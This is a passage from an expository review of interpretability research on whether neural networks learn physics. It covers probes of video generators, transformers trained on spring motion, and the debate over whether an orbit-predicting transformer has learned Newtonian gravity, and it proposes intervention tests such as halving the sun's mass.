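The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. Wilkenfeld's account requires a representation that the agent can manipulate in useful ways, no matter how many units it occupies. Principled understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz use the term, requires one procedure that covers many cases. A network could have such a procedure even if its variables were spread over hundreds of units, as long as the procedure used the same information each time.

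### Video generators compared with V-JEPA

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found that networks that learn to produce attractive videos carry more physical information than networks that learn by prediction. They probed three video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, as well as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. To see how a generator processes a real video, they ran the generator backwards in 100 small steps, from the video towards the noise that would have produced it, and recorded its activity along the way.

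Linear probes of WAN classified 81% of videos from IntPhys and InfLevel correctly, compared with 71% for the better V-JEPA 2 model. All three generators beat V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE on these collections. On the harder IntPhys 2, there was no clear difference between the generators and the other networks, and every network scored between about 55% and 68%.

The 81% and 71% are averages over all layers, so a network scores lower if probes can read its physics only in later layers. Suppose a network has 24 layers, and probes score 50% on the first 8 and 82% on the other 16. Its average would be 71%, even though two-thirds of its layers beat WAN's average of 81%. Joseph and colleagues' results suggest that V-JEPA 2 has roughly this pattern. The averages therefore reflect how widely the information is available across each network's layers more than how much is available at its best layer.

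The ranking also depends on the probe. Punzo and colleagues compared LTX-Video with several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE on IntPhys 2 and on a set of 4,943 video pairs, more than half of them from InfLevel. They used both linear probes and attentive probes, which can use changes in the activity over time. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which would happen about 17% of the time by guessing.

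| Network | How it learned | Pairs, linear (%) | Pairs, attentive (%) | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicting an encoding of missing parts | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | Filling in missing pixels | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | Generating video from noise | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

The generator did slightly better than the other two with linear probes but worst with attentive probes, even though the researchers could choose its best result from 40 combinations of layer and noise level, and from only four layers for each of the others. The IntPhys 2 scores come from 51 test scenes, so small differences in them mean little. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, so their result may mean that generators make physical information easier to read, not that they have more of it.

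Esmati and colleagues also argue that the generators build this information themselves. A generator works on a compressed version of the video, and linear probes of that version did no better than chance. But the generator receives only the compressed video, the text and any added noise, so its layers can't contain more information about the video than the compressed version does. Ghorbani showed that some of this information is easy to recover. A linear probe of WAN's compressed videos picked the possible video in only 50 to 54% of pairs. When Ghorbani first calculated how much each region changed from frame to frame, ignoring whether it got lighter or darker, a linear probe was right in 78% of pairs. The generator may still help by putting the information into a simpler form.

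Another experiment by Esmati and colleagues suggests that the layer where researchers can best read a quantity may not be the one the output depends on most. They added noise to one layer of WAN at a time while it generated a video, then used their probes to judge how plausible the result was. The physics had been most readable at layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm around layers 3 to 5. Early noise has more layers to spread through, which may explain part of this, but it doesn't explain why LTX-Video was also sensitive to noise in its late layers.

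### A network that predicts a spring

The evidence for use is more detailed in a much simpler case. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the motion of a weight bobbing on a spring without friction. Each network received a series of positions and velocities at equal time intervals and had to predict the next pair. The spring's stiffness and the interval's length varied between series, so the network had to infer from each series how the weight was moving.

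The researchers considered three methods that engineers use for such problems. One, the matrix exponential, gives the exact answer. If the weight starts at position x with velocity v and oscillates at rate ω, then after an interval t its position is x cos ωt + (v/ω) sin ωt and its velocity is v cos ωt − ωx sin ωt. The earlier agent, which tracked x and v, used the same formula for position.

For a given spring and interval, the sines and cosines are fixed, so the method needs only four numbers. If ω is 2 radians per second and t is half a second, the new position is 0.54x + 0.42v and the new velocity is −1.68x + 0.54v.

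Another method, the Taylor expansion, starts from the present position and adds corrections for velocity, acceleration and so on, but it works well only for short intervals. If the weight is at 3 centimetres and moving down at 8 centimetres per second, three corrections put it at −1.8 centimetres half a second later, close to the correct −1.7. After a full cycle of 3.14 seconds the weight is back at 3 centimetres, but the same calculation gives 84. The remaining method, linear multistep, combines several earlier positions and velocities and also needs short intervals.

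Each method uses its own intermediate numbers, such as the four above, that appear in neither the input nor the output. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for them inside the networks and graded the evidence by four questions:

1. Can a probe read the numbers off the activity?
2. Do networks with more readable numbers make better predictions?
3. Do the numbers account for most of the variation in some part of the activity? If so, that part seems to exist to hold them.
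4. If researchers replace the activity with what the numbers alone would produce, does the network still predict well? If they change the numbers, do the predictions change to match?

They count positive answers to the first two questions as correlational evidence, to the third as weak causal evidence, and to the fourth as strong causal evidence. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The last row shows the share of the 25 networks that still did better than guessing after the replacement.

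| Evidence | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers readable | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Better reading goes with better prediction | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Numbers account for activity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Predictions survive replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

If Kantamneni and colleagues had stopped after the first two rows, they could have claimed that the networks used all three methods. To see why probes could read all three sets of numbers, they created artificial activity from the matrix exponential's numbers alone. Probes found the other methods' numbers in this artificial activity about as well as they had in the real networks. All three sets depend on the same spring and interval, so a network that uses one set will seem to contain the others.

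In the most informative experiment, the researchers calculated the matrix exponential's values for a different time interval, put the corresponding activity into two of the networks, and compared the output with how the weight would have moved over that interval. The predictions followed the change best when the researchers used the matrix exponential. They got similar results by changing the oscillation rate. This is close to what a representation of the dynamics requires, because they altered how the weight moves over time rather than its position.

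The third kind of evidence is less convincing than its name suggests, because part of a network's activity could encode a quantity that no later part of the network uses. The test in the last row is also easy to pass, since a network only had to do better than one that always gives the average. When the researchers added friction, the matrix exponential's score for accounting for activity fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and they report no score for replacement. All the networks were tiny, and the data contained no measurement errors.

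### Ranking the evidence

Evidence from inside an agent supports a stronger claim when it lets us predict more exactly what the agent will do after a change. The table below ranks this evidence from weakest to strongest, and the same ranking applies to animals and people. Brain scans that reveal whether a viewer expects two objects to touch belong in the first row. Stimulating a monkey's area MT, which biases its judgement of motion, belongs with steering that changes the output. Even the strongest evidence in the table doesn't settle whether an agent understands, because some accounts of understanding also require explanations or consciousness.

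| Evidence | Claim it supports | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a quantity in new cases | The activity carries information about it | Speed in V-JEPA 2's early layers | The input may carry it just as clearly, or the probe may compute it |
| The probe beats an equally powerful probe of the input or output | The network makes the information easier to use, or has not yet shown it | Ghorbani's falling figures | The network may not use it |
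| Disabling a part harms one ability and spares others | That ability depends on the part | Local attention in V-JEPA 2 | The part may only pass information on |
| Steering changes what a separate probe reads | Researchers have found the code for the quantity | Direction in V-JEPA 2 | The output may not depend on the code |
| Steering changes the output in the predicted way | The network uses information about the system's state | The reversed balls in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* | The network may not represent how the state changes |
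| Changing a number that governs the motion changes the predictions to match | The network uses a representation of the dynamics | The spring networks of Kantamneni and colleagues | It may hold only for a narrow range of cases |

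## Apply every test to one case: a network that predicts orbits

The networks that predicted a spring's motion were tiny, and the researchers knew which formulas to look for. It is harder to tell whether a much larger network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the law of gravity. Researchers have tried probes, further training and design changes, and their results seem to contradict each other.

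### Predicting like Kepler

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His model predicted orbits very well, but it applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Newton's laws also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellites. A network that predicts orbits could have learned something like Kepler's laws or something like Newton's, and its predictions of ordinary orbits won't show which.

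In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable settings on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. The suns had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of ours, and each had up to ten planets. The network learned to predict the next positions from earlier positions only, recorded every week or every six months, without receiving any masses, speeds or forces.

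On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had stayed still. So the network predicts accurately over a wide range of orbits. The disputed claim is that it also represents how the sun's pull depends on mass and distance, and uses this to make its predictions.

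### The inductive bias probe

Every system that learns has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns to others when it generalises from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise in a way that depends on masses, positions and velocities. They tested this by fine-tuning the network, which means training it further on a new task and changes its internal settings. They call the method an inductive bias probe, but they use it to examine only the network's predictions after fine-tuning, whereas other probes are used to read internal activity.

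The method is easiest to follow in a simpler task, which MIT compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" at each move. A network trained to predict the next call never learns directly where the frog is. The test works as follows:

1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ended up.
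3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, fine-tuning a separate copy of the network each time.

The researchers then calculate two measures. *Respecting state* is how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that end on the same pad. For example, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second pad. *Distinguishing state* is 1 minus how often the network gives the same label to sequences that end on different pads. Both measures are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescaled them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative network.

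Networks did well with two or three pads and worse with more. The researchers also tested networks trained on lists of moves in Othello, where the state is the whole board. The table shows the results for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after each item. The last two columns separate pairs of different states that allow the same next moves from pairs that don't.

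| Task and network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Same next moves | Different next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pads, transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Five pads, LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The networks were more likely to merge two states if both allowed the same next moves. With five pads, the frog can make all three moves from any of the middle three pads, and the networks tended to treat those pads alike. When the researchers fine-tuned an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced still had the correct set of legal moves.

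This doesn't show that the networks lacked the rest of the state before fine-tuning. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, and the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time throughout the game. To do that, it must distinguish many boards that the fine-tuned copies merged. (The same argument is weaker for the frog. "Stay" is always legal, so a network could get a perfect score by predicting nothing else.)

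Another of Vafa and colleagues' results also suggests that the Othello transformer had learned something useful about the board that its scores did not reflect. They fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more pieces, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. Yet the earlier training had lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its score for respecting state almost unchanged. Across all the networks, though, higher scores did tend to go with better learning of such tasks.

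### Five false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks for the orbit network in which the correct output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They then tested force directly by fine-tuning the network on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, only a handful for each planet, and it predicted the force poorly at the others.

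Eight orbits are very few, so the researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems with suns of different masses. They took five random samples of its predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula each time, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

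and

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers applied the regression to predictions from a simple method that looked up the most similar cases by their true masses, positions and velocities. The regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This would fit what *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) calls fractured understanding, where a network's competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable in a limited range, instead of resting on a few general principles. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems. If the network's predictions were just inaccurate, the regression might fit different errors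 in each sample. The formulas are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned network didn't follow Newton's law, but they only weakly support the claim that it followed a different law for each sample.

The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, and asked for the other 440. Most of the results were poor. These models are now old, and the researchers didn't tell them that the numbers were forces. People often need a hint before they use something they know, as in the tumour problem, so the test is worth repeating with that information in the prompt.

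*From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats the orbit study as evidence that models often fail to learn mechanisms even when they predict well. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) draws the more cautious lesson that two models can predict equally well and work differently. It contrasts the transformer with a network from which researchers could recover the law. That network had a considerable head start, because its designers built it to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them.

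### Position codes and long memories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which covered 100 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. The network represented each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These were random at first, so the network had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space.

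The network learned this only partly. A linear probe that read positions from the trained network's codes had an R² of 0.86, and the codes turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. But the codes are only the first stage of the network. It could hardly predict positions so accurately unless its later layers used more precise positions. Poor codes may have made gravity harder to learn, but they don't show that the network had no usable distances.

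Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on actual coordinates. At first, tiny errors built up until the predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this. The researchers could then vary how many past positions the network used for each prediction.

Two positions can be enough, as they are for a freely rolling ball. A planet also falls towards the sun, so the rule for the ball needs one more term. Over a short time step

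next position ≈ 2 × latest position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network with a memory of two positions can use this formula if it can work out the acceleration. One with a memory of a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to the past path and continue it. Linear probes found signs of both methods:

| Memory | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Longer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
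| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network that seemed to fit ellipses predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Anyone who chose between the two networks by the accuracy of their forecasts would therefore pick the one whose method looks more like Kepler's.

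There are two reasons for caution about calling the other network Newtonian. First, the force can be calculated from a good prediction. From the two latest positions and the next one, you can rearrange the formula to get the acceleration, using only addition, subtraction and division by a constant. A linear probe can do the same if the network's activity carries all three positions. Second, Liu and colleagues read the force from the activity but didn't test whether changing it there would change the prediction accordingly.

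The other reason is that every sun in their data had the same strength, GM = 1, where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The network therefore never had to infer the sun's mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the suns' masses differed, and two positions aren't enough to determine a sun's mass, because a planet can pass through the same place at the same speed around a heavy sun or a light one. A shorter memory therefore doesn't solve the problem Vafa and colleagues set.

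### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, defend the original kind of network. They argue that it had learned about force and that fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge before Vafa and colleagues could measure it. They repeated the orbit experiment, trained a linear probe on the network without changing the network itself, and compared the results with fine-tuning. These are the averages over 50 test sets with conditions outside the range of training:

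| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the positions alone | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe of the untouched network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the network's later layers most. Among the units that changed most, information about speed and distance became harder to read, while information about mass did not. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun pushed the planet away.

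This is good evidence that fine-tuning can damage what a network has learned, but it explains less of the original failure than it seems to. Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, because every sun in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That was true of the test on our solar system, but the test that produced the five false laws used thousands of suns of varying mass, and the network still didn't follow Newton's law.

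The two groups may also have fine-tuned their networks differently. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a network's settings. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and got the best results with 0.0002. A higher rate could have done more damage.

The groups also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network tends to learn from new examples, so if fine-tuning on forces makes it discard distance and speed, that is a fact about how it learns. Internò and colleagues tested what the network contained before fine-tuning. A network could have a good model of orbits and be bad at building on it, like the map user in Wu's example who couldn't draw a new map. Vafa and colleagues' result is evidence that the network is bad at learning from a few examples of forces, but it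 doesn't show whether the network uses force to predict orbits.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. A linear probe could recover almost nothing about the explosion's energy from them, but after full fine-tuning, their predictions of it had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Presumably the networks learned this information during fine-tuning.

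*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that the result of fine-tuning also depends on the earlier training. The researchers fine-tuned several networks of about the same size as the original on 25 examples of force for each of 16 orbits, then scored the predicted directions from −1 to 1, where 1 means every direction is correct. A plain network scored 0.34. A network that tracked each planet relative to its star, and had also trained on how its internal activity changes over time, scored 0.54. The comparison used only one network of each kind, and the second network was not consistently better at predicting the strength of the force. Still, the same fine-tuning gave different results on different networks, so it reveals something about what they had learned before.

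### Is readable force used force?

The 0.91 correlation means that the untouched network's activity carries information about force. It doesn't show that the network follows an inverse-square law, because forces calculated from a false law can correlate just as well with the true ones. For example, if distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10, forces proportional to 1/r have a correlation of about 0.96 with the correct forces, which are proportional to 1/r².

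It also doesn't show that the network predicts orbits by working out forces. A probe could read force with an R² of about 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95) even from the network of Liu and colleagues that seemed to fit ellipses. The data and networks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but force can evidently be read from a Kepler-like network too. Internò and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They derive a limit on a linear probe's error that gets smaller as the network's predictions improve, whatever method the network uses to make them.

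They also picked the layer that did best on the same 50 test sets, which favours the probe a little. They compared the probe with a probe of the positions alone, but not with a probe of an untrained network. The averages also hide some failures. When they tested the probe on our solar system, its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. For Uranus it was about 0.8, but the probe's force was wrong by about 70%, since a correlation ignores errors of scale.

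The law that Internò and colleagues recovered is very approximate. They ran a symbolic regression on the probe's output, and their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they describe as residual noise. The inverse-square part is there, but neither mass multiplies it, as Newton's law requires. Another formula from the same probe was

F ≈ 1 / (1/r + 1.16)

This gives 0.46 at a distance of 1 and 0.79 at a distance of 10, so the force gets stronger as the planet moves away. The probe's output clearly contains something related to distance, but only someone who already knew Newton's law could pick it out from these formulas.

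More recent evidence makes it less certain that even force can be read from these networks. Christou and colleagues trained linear probes to read acceleration from four of their orbit networks, leaving the networks unchanged. The probes' errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, on a scale where always predicting zero acceleration scores 1. Their networks had trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million sequences, and some used changes in position instead of absolute positions, so the result doesn't refute Internò and colleagues. But it shows that a network can learn to forecast orbits to some extent without force becoming easy to read.

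Christou and colleagues also warn about scores for direction. On one elongated orbit, a network trained to predict force scored 0.37 for direction. Replacing all its predictions with one fixed arrow, its average prediction for that orbit, gave 0.39. A planet on such an orbit spends most of its time on one side of the sun, far from it, so a fixed arrow is often roughly right.

Steering the activity that carries force would show whether the network uses it, but Internò and colleagues report no such experiment.

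### Halve the sun

A change in the sun's mass would separate a network that works out forces from one that continues a curve. Suppose a planet circles at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, and GM is 1. The speed it needs to escape is

v = √(2GM / r)

which is about 1.41, so the planet stays in orbit. Now halve the sun's mass without touching the planet. GM falls to 0.5, and the escape speed becomes √(2 × 0.5 / 1) = 1. The planet is already moving at exactly that speed, so it leaves and never returns. A network that just continues the curve would predict the same circle as before.

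Going once round the old circle takes 6.28 units of time. The two predictions soon separate:

| Time since the change | Distance from the sun, same circle | Distance from the sun, halved sun | Gap between the predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 3.14 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.35 |
| 6.28 | 1 | 3.72 | 4.27 |

The tester should compare positions, not just check whether the planet escapes. The planet is exactly at escape speed, so a tiny error in the network's arithmetic could turn an escape into a very long ellipse. Positions also reveal more about the force law. If the force were proportional to 1/r and matched the real force at a distance of 1, the planet would still move outwards at first, but it would turn back at a distance of about 2.2. Doubling the sun's mass in another trial helps detect a network that sends planets outwards after any change, because the planet should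 instead fall to a third of its original distance before swinging out again.

The network also needs an input that shows the sun has changed, since even an astronomer who didn't know about the change would predict the circle. One solution is to train a network on many solar systems with the sun's mass as an extra input, then halve that input partway through an orbit. A network that calculates the pull from mass and distance would change its prediction at the next step, but one that continues curves could have ignored the mass during training, because the past path was enough to predict the rest. Success would be more informative than failure, since a network might fail only because no sun in its training data changed mass during an orbit.

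A network could pass this test and still use ellipses. Half the length of an orbit's long axis, a, follows from the planet's present distance and speed and the sun's strength:

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

With GM at 1, a is 1, which is correct for the circle. With GM at 0.5, 1/a is zero, so the orbit never closes. A network that recalculated the ellipse from these quantities would predict the escape correctly, and its description of the planet's state would be equivalent to Newton's. It would fail only if it inferred the ellipse from the planet's past path.

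The two-position network of Liu and colleagues has no input for mass, and GM was 1 throughout its training. It would therefore predict the same circle after the sun's mass was halved, even if it worked out a force at every step. To test whether it uses a force, researchers would have to change the activity inside the network that appears to represent force. Suppose the sun is at x = 0 and the planet has just moved from x = 0.98 to x = 1, the rightmost point of the circle. In a straight line, it would go on to x = 1.02, but the sun's pull brings it back to 0.98. Halving the activity should move the prediction to about 1.00. If the prediction stays at 0.98, the network isn't using that activity to make it.

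The original network also receives no masses, but it was trained on suns of many different masses, so it may have an internal value for the strength of the current sun's gravity. Internò and colleagues could read the mass from its activity. Researchers could halve that value, much as Kantamneni and colleagues changed the oscillation rate inside the spring networks, and compare the predicted path with the escaping planet's. If the predicted planet escaped along the right path, and fell inwards by the right amount when they doubled the value, that would be strong evidence that the network uses a representation of how gravity moves planets.
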